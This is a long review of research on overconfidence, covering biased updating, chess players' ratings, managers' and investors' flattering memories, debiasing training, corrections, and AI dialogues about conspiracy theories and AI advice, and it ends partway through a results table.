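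Even a moderate asymmetry in how people weigh good and bad news can make their beliefs much less accurate when feedback is noisy. A person in the bottom half should expect about two bad signals for every good one. If they start out believing they have a 50% chance of being in the top half, two bad signals and one good one should lower that to 33%. With the weights of the people who had read the favourable article, it would fall only to about 47%, because the good signal nearly cancels the two bad ones. (This estimate leaves out a separate tendency to drift back towards 50%, which the researchers also measured.) Clear feedback is much harder to discount. If a report were right 95% of the time and people gave bad news the same reduced weight, a single bad report would take them from 50% to about 20%. An exam mark is closer to this clear kind of feedback, while a month of trading results is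 closer to the noisy kind.

Distorted beliefs also affect what people do. When Möbius and colleagues changed people's beliefs about their ability, those people also changed their decisions about entering a competition. The effect was similar for people who updated with more bias and with less, so the more biased ones did not seem to correct for their bias when deciding. This suggests that a correction can change behaviour if people believe it, at least when they make the decision soon after.

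### What makes people less defensive

People may indulge a flattering belief only while nothing is about to disprove it. Drobner (2022), in *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, tested this by giving 200 students a noisy signal about how they ranked within a group of four on an IQ test. Half knew they would learn their true rank at the end of the session, and half knew they would not. All had a financial incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

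Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, re-analysed the data and reproduced the original numbers. For each rank of change that Bayes' rule called for, students who would never learn their rank moved their beliefs by 0.67 of a rank after good news but only 0.08 after bad news. Among students who would soon learn their rank, the figures were 0.53 and 0.65, which did not clearly differ. The students who would never learn their rank still lowered their estimates after bad news, by about a third of a rank or slightly more, but the size of the drop hardly depended on how much the evidence warranted. This resembles Eil and Rao's finding that people disregard the strength of bad news.

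The students who expected no answer also rated the IQ test as more important after good news than after bad, while those who expected an answer showed no clear sign of this. So expecting an answer seemed to reduce both the biased updating and the excuses.

The result is promising but fragile. When Batmanov and Grigoryeva left out students who had made a basic error in updating, several of the main estimates were no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the sample was smaller. Even in the full data, the difference between the two groups' asymmetries is 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.39, just short of statistical significance. Re-analysing the same 200 students also cannot replace testing a new sample. Drobner and Goerg's later experiment supports half of the finding. Its participants knew they would not learn the truth and were biased when the test seemed important, but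 the experiment had no group that expected to learn the truth.

Tools may have to reveal the truth soon to stop people explaining away unwelcome feedback. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy gave people noisy signals about their rank on similar puzzles and revealed their true rank four weeks later. People still responded unequally to favourable and unfavourable signals. A quiz that gives the answers at the end of the session would reveal the truth soon enough, but an annual appraisal would not. The delay also leaves time for biased memory, another way overconfidence can survive.

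Self-affirmation is a more popular remedy. People write about something they value, such as their family or religion, before receiving a threatening message. The idea is that a person who feels secure in one part of life is less defensive in another. *The Impact of Self-Affirmation on Health-Behavior Change* (Epton, Harris and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments in which people did this before reading about risks to their health. Self-affirmation increased their acceptance of the message by 0.17 standard deviations and changed their behaviour by 0.32. The larger effect on behaviour is surprising, but the two figures came from different sets of experiments. Health advice also threatens people in a different way from proof that they are bad at something they take pride in.

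Self-affirmation has a mixed record in replications. In *New Evidence on Self-Affirmation Effects*, Hanselman, Rozek and colleagues (2017) repeated a large, apparently successful school trial in the same setting with the same procedures. They found no benefit, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but a very small one. Both trials aimed to narrow racial gaps in school achievement, so the result doesn't refute the claim about defensiveness, but it is a reason not to rely on a short writing exercise.

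Trainers could instead make the feedback less threatening by playing down what it measures. In Drobner and Goerg's experiment, people who had read that IQ tests are a poor measure of intelligence gave good and bad news equal weight. But people who learn that a test hardly matters may believe their score and still not change their behaviour. Getting people to vouch for a test in advance has a similar weakness, because Sheldon and colleagues' students found fault with the skill instead. Asking people to vouch for both the test and the skill would leave fewer excuses, but it could also make them more likely to disbelieve the score, if Drobner and Goerg are right that one defence replaces the other.

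Choosing people who are eager to learn about themselves may not help either. In the experiment with photographs of eyes, Heine and colleagues expected people who wanted to know their strengths and weaknesses to be less defensive. Dolan reports that they were more defensive, as were people who described themselves as mindful. Heine suspects that the result for mindfulness is partly due to the questionnaire. People who rated themselves as mindful also tended to be vain about how caring and helpful they were, so it may have picked out people with a flattering view of themselves.

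## Overconfidence that survives years of feedback

Tournament chess players get close to ideal feedback on their skill. Chess federations give each player an Elo rating, which rises when they score better than expected and falls when they score worse. Tournaments display the ratings beside players' names, and players discuss them with one another. If overconfidence came only from poor feedback, experienced chess players should have very little of it.

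### Chess players and their ratings

In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. Players gave their official rating and the rating they thought would reflect their true current ability. On average, they knew their official rating (Young, 2025) but put their true ability 89 points above it. About 29% thought their rating was accurate, 14% thought it was too high, and the rest, a little under 60%, thought it was too low.

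The Elo formula shows how large a gap of 89 points is. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the share of the points the player should expect is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Two equally rated players have D = 0 and should each expect 50%. A player who is really 89 points stronger than an opponent should expect 1/(1 + 0.599), or about 62.5%. So in a ten-game match against someone with the same rating, the average player in the survey in effect expected to win by 6.25 to 3.75.

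Players also predicted the results of such matches directly. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*, those with average ratings expected to win six games out of ten against an equally rated opponent. That score corresponds to a gap of about 70 rating points, which roughly agrees with their estimates of their "true ability". Players asked about "true ability" might think of how they play when rested and well prepared, but a ten-game match would include some bad days, so the match predictions weaken this explanation for their high estimates.

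A better excuse is that ratings lag behind ability. After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed multiple of the difference between their actual and expected scores. Suppose the multiple is 20 and a player is now 89 points better than their rating. Against opponents with the same rating, they score 0.625 a game on average instead of the expected 0.5, so they gain 20 × (0.625 − 0.5) = 2.5 points a game at first, and less as the gap narrows. Closing half the gap takes about 24 games. Someone who improves quickly and seldom plays in tournaments could therefore be right that their rating is too low.

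Heck and colleagues therefore looked up the ratings again and found that only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they had claimed after a year. Young gives about 8%, both at six months and at a year. This test is strict, because even if all of these players had been right, their ratings would have approached the proper level gradually and then fluctuated around it, so perhaps half or fewer would have been at or above it on any given day. But 11.3% is far below half, and Young reports that the researchers found no evidence that these players had been better than their ratings.

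Low-rated players overestimated themselves most, while top-rated players were accurate. Lag could still explain part of this difference, because the low-rated group probably includes more children and beginners, who tend to improve fastest. However, lag should matter mainly for players like these, and Heck and colleagues found signs of overconfidence in every sociodemographic group they examined.

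The study had no comparison group of players without ratings, so it cannot show how overconfident chess players would be with less feedback. *Overconfidence in tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2010) offers a rough comparison with poker, where players know less about their opponents' ability. Players of each game forecast where they would finish in a tournament and were paid according to their accuracy. Both groups overestimated how well they would do, but the chess players' forecasts were informed guesses, while the poker players' were random apart from the optimism. Luck matters more in poker, so the difference isn't all due to ratings. Still, ratings may help players judge who is likely to finish ahead of whom while leaving most of them too hopeful. Calibration training did roughly the opposite, lowering people's confidence without improving their discrimination.

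### Store managers and the Bayesian benchmark

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies a chain of food and beverage stores that ranks its managers every quarter. The ranking combines profits, sales growth, a rating by an undercover customer and a review by a regional manager. It determines a bonus, typically about 22% of base salary for the quarter. Each manager receives the full ranking and discusses the results with a senior manager.

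Late in 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in. A correct prediction earned about $22, and the researchers promised not to show the company anyone's answers. 47% of managers did worse than they had predicted, and 17% did better.

That difference does not prove that the managers were overconfident. They had to name only the fifth they were most likely to finish in. A manager who sees a 24% chance of finishing in the top fifth and a 19% chance of each of the others should bet on the top, although she will probably be wrong. If mildly encouraging signs are common, nearly everyone could sensibly make that bet. A statistical test by Huffman and colleagues, using only the predictions and results, could not rule out that all the managers had reasoned correctly.

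The researchers therefore worked out what each manager should have predicted from her own past rankings. They assumed that there are five types of manager, from weakest to strongest, and that a new manager is equally likely to be any of them. They then used the company's records to estimate how often each type finishes in each fifth of the rankings. With these estimates, they used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely a manager is to be each type, given the results she has seen so far. From those probabilities they calculated the fifth she is most likely to finish in next.

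For example, suppose managers are either strong, finishing in the top half in 70% of quarters, or weak, finishing there in 30%. A manager who starts with even odds of being strong finishes in the top half in two of her first six quarters. Each good quarter multiplies her odds of being strong by 7/3 and each bad one by 3/7, so the odds are now 9 to 49, a probability of about 16%. Her chance of finishing in the top half next quarter is 0.16 × 0.7 + 0.84 × 0.3, or about 36%, so she should predict the bottom half.

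If success in an earlier job had made her 90% sure that she was strong, the same six quarters would lower her confidence only to 62%, and she could still reasonably predict the top half. After six more quarters with the same mix of results, her confidence would be 23% and she should predict the bottom half. Confidence from before the job can therefore justify optimism in new managers but not in experienced ones. In the real company, overconfidence was about as common among managers with more than two years of experience, although Huffman and colleagues calculated that two years was long enough to correct even quite extreme starting beliefs.

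| Managers' predictions compared with | Predicted a higher fifth | Predicted a lower fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Their actual result that quarter | 47% | 17% |
| A statistical forecast from their past results | 48% | 21% |
| The fifth they had finished in most often | 43% | 25% |
| The Bayesian model | 45% | 26% |
| The Bayesian model with private information | 43% | 25% |
| The Bayesian model with distorted memories | 24% | 23% |

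The 48% and 21% figures cover only 77 managers, because the statistical forecast needed a long record for each one. The other comparisons with past results gave similar figures.

Managers might also have known something the rankings didn't show, such as that a large office was about to open next door. The researchers added private information to the model in whatever form best fitted the managers' predictions, but this hardly reduced the gap. When many people have strong evidence about where they stand, a few may have good private reasons to expect to do much better, but far fewer than half will have such reasons.

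Overconfident managers performed no better or worse overall than other managers in the next two quarters. They tended to have higher profits and worse customer service scores, though not in every analysis. They also hired fewer assistant managers than company guidelines recommended for their stores. In one exercise, a manager earned money if a worker solved a brain teaser, and could pay to choose which of two puzzles the worker got. Overconfident managers were more willing to pay, although the puzzles were equally hard and the worker could have chosen instead.

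These are correlations in a small group, but they are evidence about behaviour as well as stated beliefs. Overconfident managers seem to rely less on other people. It isn't clear that the company would gain by correcting their overconfidence, because their stores did just as well overall.

### Flattering memories

In the same session, the managers tried to remember their rank in a quarter whose results they had received about two months earlier. They earned $1.50 if they came within ten places. Some 56% remembered a rank that was too good by more than ten places, and 24% one that was too bad. On average, they remembered a rank more than 30 places better than their actual one, in a company with fewer than about 300 stores. Managers who had finished near the top remembered accurately. Those in the middle also erred upwards, so the pattern arose not only because the lowest-ranked had no room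 to err downwards.

Managers with flattering memories were about 20 percentage points more likely to overpredict than others who had done equally well. Once Huffman and colleagues allowed for distorted memories in their model, the managers' predictions were no longer lopsided (last row of the table). This result somewhat overstates how well the model fits, because the researchers classified each manager as having accurate or distorted memories according to which assumption best matched her prediction. But the model still fitted better than the others when they applied a single assumption about distorted memory to everyone.

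Confidence could also affect memory. A manager who has forgotten her rank has to guess it, and if she thinks she is good at her job, she will guess high. Showing her the old table would then correct her memory without changing her opinion of herself.

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, followed people after they received feedback on a cognitive ability test. Good news had a lasting effect on their beliefs about themselves, while the effect of bad news faded. Huffman and colleagues, describing the same experiment, note that people remembered the feedback accurately straight afterwards but not a month later. A researcher who tested them only on the day would have concluded that the feedback had worked.

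The bias was smaller when people stood to gain from being accurate. This suggests that, with that incentive, some of them could still recall the bad news or took more care to retain it. It also suggests that $1.50 may have been too little to get the managers' best efforts.

Economists usually take such results as evidence of motivated belief, in which people forget bad news because they would rather believe something better. Conlon (2024), in *Memory Rehearsal and Belief Biases*, offers an explanation that doesn't require this motive. People like to think and talk about their successes, which makes those successes easier to remember later. People whose memory is patchy for this reason would also try harder when paid to be accurate, so the effect of payment cannot show which explanation is right.

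Conlon told people how many classes to list in which they had done well and how many in which they had done badly. They were then randomly assigned to discuss three of their successes or three of their failures with a large language model. A week later, they remembered 72% of the classes they had discussed and 46% of the rest. Those who had discussed successes thought that 62% of the classes on their list had been successes, while those who had discussed failures thought 45% had been. People did not allow for the effect of the conversations on what came to mind. When Conlon let them choose a topic, 45% wanted to discuss only successes and 10% only failures, and hardly anyone mentioned that their choice might affect their memory.

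People who forget their failures in order to feel better have a reason to avoid a tool that shows them their record, because correcting them takes away something they value. Those who forget because they seldom think about their failures have no reason to avoid it, since a reminder helps them. In Conlon's experiment, the group that talked about failures later remembered more failures than successes, which suggests that regular discussions of mistakes could also be useful.

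### Investors who look up their returns

In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, Walters and Fernbach (2021) asked 411 American investors to recall the returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2019, and then look them up. For the first investment, they remembered an average return of 44.1% and reported an actual one of 39.8%; for the second, the figures were 40.6% and 33.5%. They expected to beat the stock market by 13 percentage points over the next year, and those whose memories most exaggerated their returns were the most confident.

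In a second study, investors tried to recall up to ten trades each. They remembered their returns as higher than they were and were much more likely to forget losses than gains, the researchers write in The Conversation. *Investor Memory*, by Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, reports a similar imbalance, according to Bocconi University.

However, memory explains only a small part of the overconfidence in the first study. The average memory error was 5.7 percentage points, and in the study's regression each point of error was associated with about 0.2 points of extra overconfidence. Memory errors therefore account for about 1.1 of the 13 points by which investors expected to beat the market. Recall of two trades is a crude measure of memory, which probably makes the link look weaker than it is, but the link would have to be many times stronger to explain most of the overconfidence.

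Walters and Fernbach tested the effect of seeing past returns in a third study of 366 investors, half of whom looked up their own before making predictions. Those who did still expected to beat the market, but by much less than the others. INSEAD Knowledge reports that they also made fewer trades with money the researchers had given them. The effect seems larger than one would expect from correcting people's memories of a few returns alone. Going through a list of losing trades may also lead people to give those losses more weight. But the investors made their predictions soon after looking, so the study does not show whether the effect would last once they were used to seeing the list.

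### Hoping to do better next time

People can also remember their past results accurately and still expect to do better next time. Simons, who also worked on the chess study, followed competitive players at a local bridge club for two months. The players predicted their results before each session, and afterwards learned the actual result and how accurate their prediction had been. They knew their relative skill and remembered their past performance without bias, yet they kept overpredicting, especially the weaker players.

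Simons suggests that overconfident bridge players expect to "do better this time". He cites research by Helzer and Dunning in which people predicting their own performance relied more on what they hoped to achieve than on what they had achieved. A bridge player's prediction may therefore be partly a goal. If so, it is a poor forecast, but the player would not necessarily bet heavily on it.

Similarly, in the laboratory experiment *Seeing what you want to see* (2014), accurate feedback made people better at the task but left their exaggerated expectations of success unchanged. By contrast, feedback greatly improved people's predictions in *The unskilled-and-unaware problem and performance feedback* (2025), an experiment on typing. Many had overestimated how well they would do, and learning how other people had done helped as much as learning their own results. Perhaps typing is so repetitive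 that it leaves little room to hope that the next attempt will be different, whereas a bridge player can always hope to play the next hand better.

Biased memory and optimism probably both contribute, by amounts that vary with the activity. Memory cannot explain much of the overconfidence in chess and bridge, because the players knew their records. It may explain more among the store managers, whose memories were often wrong by dozens of places. But the managers may have misremembered because they were overconfident, and nobody tested what they would have predicted with the old tables in front of them.

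If the problem is memory, a tool should show people their record when they make a decision, not just once a quarter. Walters and Fernbach suggest something like this for investors, with brokers displaying past returns on their trading platforms (University of Colorado Boulder, 2021). The display would have to include losing shares that the investor still holds, because a list of completed sales could make someone who sells winners and keeps losers look skilled.

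If the problem is optimism, showing people their record will do less. Chess players already see their ratings at every tournament, and most of them think they are better than their ratings indicate. Simons's players stayed overconfident even though they got feedback after every session that set their predictions beside their results, which seems a more direct remedy. It may work better to stop relying on the person's own forecast. A company could plan the next quarter from a manager's past results and depart from them only if she can name something that has changed, such as a new assistant or a competitor that has closed. She might remain just as hopeful, but the company's plans would no longer depend on her optimism.

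## Counterarguments, debiasing lessons and persuasive dialogue

A chess player who dismisses a rating might still find it hard to dismiss a good objection. Unlike a score, which shows people how often they are wrong, a counterargument shows them why they might be wrong in a particular case. Researchers have tried asking people to produce counterarguments themselves, teaching them about common errors and, more recently, having an AI system argue with them.

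### Considering the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) argued that many biased judgments arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. For example, people with strong views on capital punishment tend to find more fault with a study when its results contradict those views. Lord and colleagues had some participants ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. This reduced the bias more than telling people to be fair did.

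Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had already tried something similar on overconfidence itself in *Reasons for Confidence*. They asked 200 volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and had them state the chance that each answer was right. For the last 30 questions, the volunteers had to write down one or more reasons before giving that figure. One group wrote the best reason for their chosen answer, another wrote the best reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

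Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, but writing a supporting reason had no effect, presumably because people think of those anyway. Writing one of each helped so little that the improvement could have been chance. Koriat and colleagues noticed that the objections in this group were often weak and only qualified the supporting reason beside them. They then had 44 people write a reason for each of the two answers before choosing one, and calibration still did not improve. The technique therefore seems fragile. It is also hard to follow, since 11 of the 66 people told to write objections wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

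In an earlier experiment, 68 people listed every reason they could think of for and against both answers and rated the strength of each. Their calibration improved markedly, but their confidence in a particular answer still depended on the reasons in its favour. The strength of the first reason for the chosen answer had a correlation of 0.66 with confidence, while the correlation for reasons against it was about zero. Koriat and colleagues suggest that the exercise lowered people's confidence in general without getting them to weigh the objections to each answer. Calibration training also tends to lower confidence in general.

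*Known Unknowns* (2015) counts listing reasons for the other answer among the successes of research on overconfidence, but also tests asking people to list what they don't know about a question. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence more, and it lowered confidence only on topics where people had been too sure.

Lawyers seem harder to help. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers estimated their chances of reaching goals they had set for their cases. Some also wrote down reasons they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration. A lawyer preparing a case has presumably thought about the other side's arguments for months, so listing reasons for failure may add little. This result matters more than one about trivia questions because lawyers use such predictions to advise clients on whether to settle.

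### Explaining how something works

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed that people overrate their understanding of how everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks work, a bias psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. When people try to explain step by step how one of these objects works, they realise how little they know and lower their estimate. An advantage of using this exercise to correct overconfidence is that people discover the gap themselves when they run out of things to write, so they do not have to accept a score from someone else.

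Fernbach and colleagues (2013) predicted in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* that the same exercise would moderate political opinions. In their experiments, people who explained in detail how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and then took more moderate positions. People who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy did not. Koriat's volunteers similarly gained nothing from writing down reasons in their own favour. People who had explained a policy also gave less money to groups campaigning on it, which is a change in behaviour.

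The effect on opinions has not held up. FORRT's database entry for *Political Extremism* lists two papers that report failed replications of the study. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three experiments with about 1,050 people in total. After trying to explain the policies, participants again said they understood them less well, but their opinions were no more moderate. Walker and colleagues (2023) found that people took more extreme positions when they described how they understood a policy.

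So the exercise seems to correct people's overconfidence in their understanding but not to moderate their opinions. That isn't necessarily irrational. Someone may admit they have no idea how a carbon tax would work and still support one because they trust the economists who recommend it.

### Games and courses against bias

*Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015), funded by a US intelligence agency, tested computer games and videos that teach people about biases. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour and repeatedly faces decisions that tempt people into error. After each level, experts explain the errors, and the player learns how biased their own decisions were and does practice problems with immediate feedback. The videos explain the same errors in about half the time but give no feedback. One of the errors is confirmation bias, the tendency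 to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. Koriat and colleagues blamed a similar tendency for overconfidence.

| Training | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

The researchers assigned people to a game or a video at random, so the games probably worked better, though by the last test the second game's lead was small enough to be due to chance. Learning more about biases does not seem to explain the games' advantage. Straight after the training, people who had watched the first video scored higher on recognising biases than people who had played the game (69 against 59 out of 100), yet they showed more bias in their own answers.

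Everyone in these experiments received some training, which makes the falls in bias harder to interpret. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which some people watched an irrelevant video. They were also less biased eight weeks later, apparently because they had practised on the tests, but they improved less than people who had played the games.

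All of these scores come from test questions. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether training affected a decision that students did not connect with it. They offered the first game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students also worked on a case in an ordinary class, either before or after their training session. They had to decide whether a motor racing team whose engine sometimes fails should race or withdraw at a substantial cost.

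The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The story and the potential winnings favour racing, and a graph of past engine failures shows no clear link with temperature. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without a failure, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the training game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The original article says trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the relative reduction calculated from these percentages is 19%, which is the number in the abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the training changed the decision of about 13 students in every 100, though most trained students still chose to race.

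The trained students were also slightly less confident in their decisions, by about 3.6 percentage points, but this did not explain why fewer of them raced. They gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, against 2.07), which did seem to explain the difference, though students may have written those arguments to justify a choice they had already made. Lower confidence also did not explain why Sieck and Arkes's prompt got people to open the juror equation more often.

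Students picked their own training sessions, so the more careful ones may have trained earlier. Sellier and colleagues best address this by comparing students who trained within three days before or after the case, who were probably much alike. Of those who had already trained, 48% chose to race, against 73% of those who had not yet trained. The evidence that the effect lasts is weaker. Of the 57 students who had played the game six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, which is nine points below the untrained group, but a difference of that size could easily be chance in a group this small.

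Korteling and colleagues looked for studies of whether training against biases lasts at least two weeks or carries over to real decisions. They found 12, and only the study by Sellier and colleagues measured whether the training carried over to behaviour. Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students in that study had learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses rather than become less biased in general. They may well be right, but the trick is still useful if it keeps people from racing with an engine that is bound to fail. Only one of the 12 studies, by Aczel and colleagues, covered overconfidence, and it found no lasting improvement in any individual bias after four weeks.

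Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, pooled 41 trials that randomly assigned students to debiasing lessons or a comparison group. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 60% of untrained students. The researchers found none of the trials they reviewed clearly sound, and they say more research is needed on whether the lessons change real decisions.

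*Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports much larger effects from a much longer course, which lasts a whole semester. The teacher introduces each rule with an easy example and gets the students to commit to it. One rule is to ignore time and money already spent when deciding what to do next, and its easy example is a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort they have put into it. For the rest of the semester, the students work on harder cases, and the teacher reminds them of what they agreed to when they break a rule. Low scorers on the emotional intelligence test had got out of a similar commitment by finding another complaint, but these students were accepting a rule about arguments, which hurts less than accepting a bad score.

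Before and after the course, students read short arguments and rated how good a reason the facts gave for the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). When the argument relied on money or effort already spent, the 113 trained students lowered their average rating from 5.4 to 1.4. The average rating from students in other philosophy classes stayed at about 5.5.

The test also included two reasonable arguments, and the trained students rated these nearly as highly as before (4.0 instead of 4.2, and 5.9 instead of 6.1). So they had learned which arguments to distrust, rather than becoming more sceptical of everything. On a test with new questions 16 months later, large differences remained on four of the five rules. But only 94 of the 397 students took that test, and only 28 of those had attended the class. Students had also chosen their own courses. The teacher of the class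 was one of the researchers who sent the test, which gave former students a strong hint about which rules to apply.

### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

People tend to think they are less biased than others, which is called the bias blind spot. It could make lessons about bias useless, because students may learn a list of errors and then spot them only in other people. Morewedge and colleagues' first game reduced the blind spot by 0.98 standard deviations, and two months later the reduction was still 0.89. These figures measure how people rate themselves, though, not how they decide. Korteling and colleagues report that Shaw's team tried a different game and a video, but neither reduced the blind spot.

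Trouche and colleagues (2016) got people to criticise their own reasoning without first persuading them that they were biased. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Later they judged arguments presented as other people's, but one was their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected it, and they were more likely to do so if their original answer had been wrong.

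So people can often find the faults in their own reasoning, but they don't look hard for them when they think of it as their own. A hospital could use this by mixing a doctor's old case notes with those of colleagues and asking the doctor to critique them all. Even if the doctor found faults in their own notes, they might not be more careful with the next patient.

### Whether corrections backfire

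Arguing with confident people could also make them more confident. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave people mock news articles, some of which corrected a misleading claim. Conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. If this "backfire effect" were common, tools that reveal errors could do harm.

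Corrections do not seem to backfire often. Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired, even though they chose divisive issues on which one would expect people to resist correction.

But people who accept a corrected fact may change little else. Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to study fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. After reading them, Trump's supporters had more accurate beliefs about matters such as the crime rate but liked him just as much. This need not be stubbornness, because people support a candidate for many reasons and a single statistic is seldom the main one. A study of factual beliefs therefore cannot show how people will vote.

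### Arguing with an AI about conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether evidence can weaken belief in conspiracy theories on 2,190 believers. Many researchers have thought that these theories meet a psychological need, in which case facts should hardly affect those who believe them. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI system summed this up in one statement, and the person rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued with them about the evidence they had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

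In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out why this works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants' initial belief in their chosen theory averaged about 81 out of 100.

| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
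| First | AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | AI told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | One message from the AI, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

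Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The first experiment could reliably detect only reductions of more than half, so telling people about the AI's aim, for instance, might still weaken the effect somewhat. But the result without facts is some evidence against the worry that participants were just being agreeable. The AI still said that the theory was false and tried to talk people out of it, so agreeable participants should have gone along with that version too.

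Deference to a machine does not fully explain why people changed their minds. Those who trusted AI less changed their minds less, but even people well below average in trust lowered their belief by about 11 points more than the comparison group. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations worked whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the result to beliefs deeply rooted in prejudice.

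These findings suggest that confident people don't always explain away what they don't want to hear. People who called their theory very important to their understanding of the world still lowered their belief by an average of 8 points in the versions that used facts, perhaps partly because the AI answered the evidence each person gave, which a leaflet or news article cannot do. However, nobody in these experiments had to accept that they were bad at something, and people may find it easier to give up a theory about the moon landings than a flattering view of their own skill.

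Most believers also still thought that their theory was at least as likely to be true as false. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 1.5% of those who had talked about something else. A fall from 80 to 66 would not change the behaviour of someone who acts on any belief they think is probably true.

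The evidence on behaviour is weak. MIT Sloan reports that participants in the 2024 research said they would be more likely to unfollow people who promote conspiracy theories, and more willing to argue with them, but these are intentions rather than observed behaviour. The 2026 experiments measured only participants' stated beliefs immediately after the conversation.

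## When an AI system contradicts the user

The AI in the conspiracy experiments disputed beliefs that people seldom have to act on. In other experiments, an AI system contradicts an answer that a person has just given, and the person immediately decides whether to change it. Participants usually earn money for right answers, so this decision counts as behaviour, though on a small scale.

### Counting good and bad changes of mind

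In the standard experiment, a person answers a question alone and often rates their confidence. They then see the AI's answer, sometimes with its confidence or an explanation, and either keep their own answer or change it. Researchers pick the questions so that the AI is wrong on a known share of them. Some researchers skip the first step and show the AI's answer immediately, but then they can't tell whether a person who agrees with the AI changed their mind or already held that view.

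People seldom change an answer when the AI agrees with it, so disagreements are the most informative cases. In a made-up example, three people each disagree with an AI on 40 yes-or-no questions. For each person, the AI is right on 28 questions and the person is right on the other 12.

| What happened | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly switched to the AI's answer | 18 | 12 | 28 |
| Wrongly refused to switch | 10 | 16 | 0 |
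| Wrongly switched | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Rightly kept their own answer | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| **Right in the end** | **28** | **16** | **28** |

Anna and Ben both switched to the AI's answer 20 times out of 40, so measuring only how often people switched would show no difference between them. But Anna was right 28 times and Ben only 16. Ben rejected the AI 16 times when it was right, which is called under-reliance, and followed it eight times when it was wrong, which is called over-reliance.

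Anna accepted 18 of the 28 corrections she should have accepted (64%) and kept 10 of the 12 answers she should have kept (83%). Ben's rates were 43% and 33%. Carla accepted every correction, so her rates were 100% and 0%, and she got as many answers right as Anna. When an AI is right in 70% of disagreements, a person needs quite good judgment to do better than someone who always accepts its answer.

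### People who overrate themselves

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, used these two rates to test whether people who overrate themselves refuse good advice. They recruited 249 people online to answer two sets of six logic questions, each with four options. People chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then revise their own, earning £0.10 for each final answer that was right. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, people estimated how many of their final answers were right.

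Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions. For half the participants, these were a tutorial that showed the correct answer and, if they had answered wrongly, explained why the correct answer was right and theirs was wrong. Separately, half the participants saw explanations with the AI's advice throughout. These explanations highlighted the phrases that had most influenced the AI's choice.

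| First six questions | Underrated themselves | Accurate | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched when they disagreed with the AI | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
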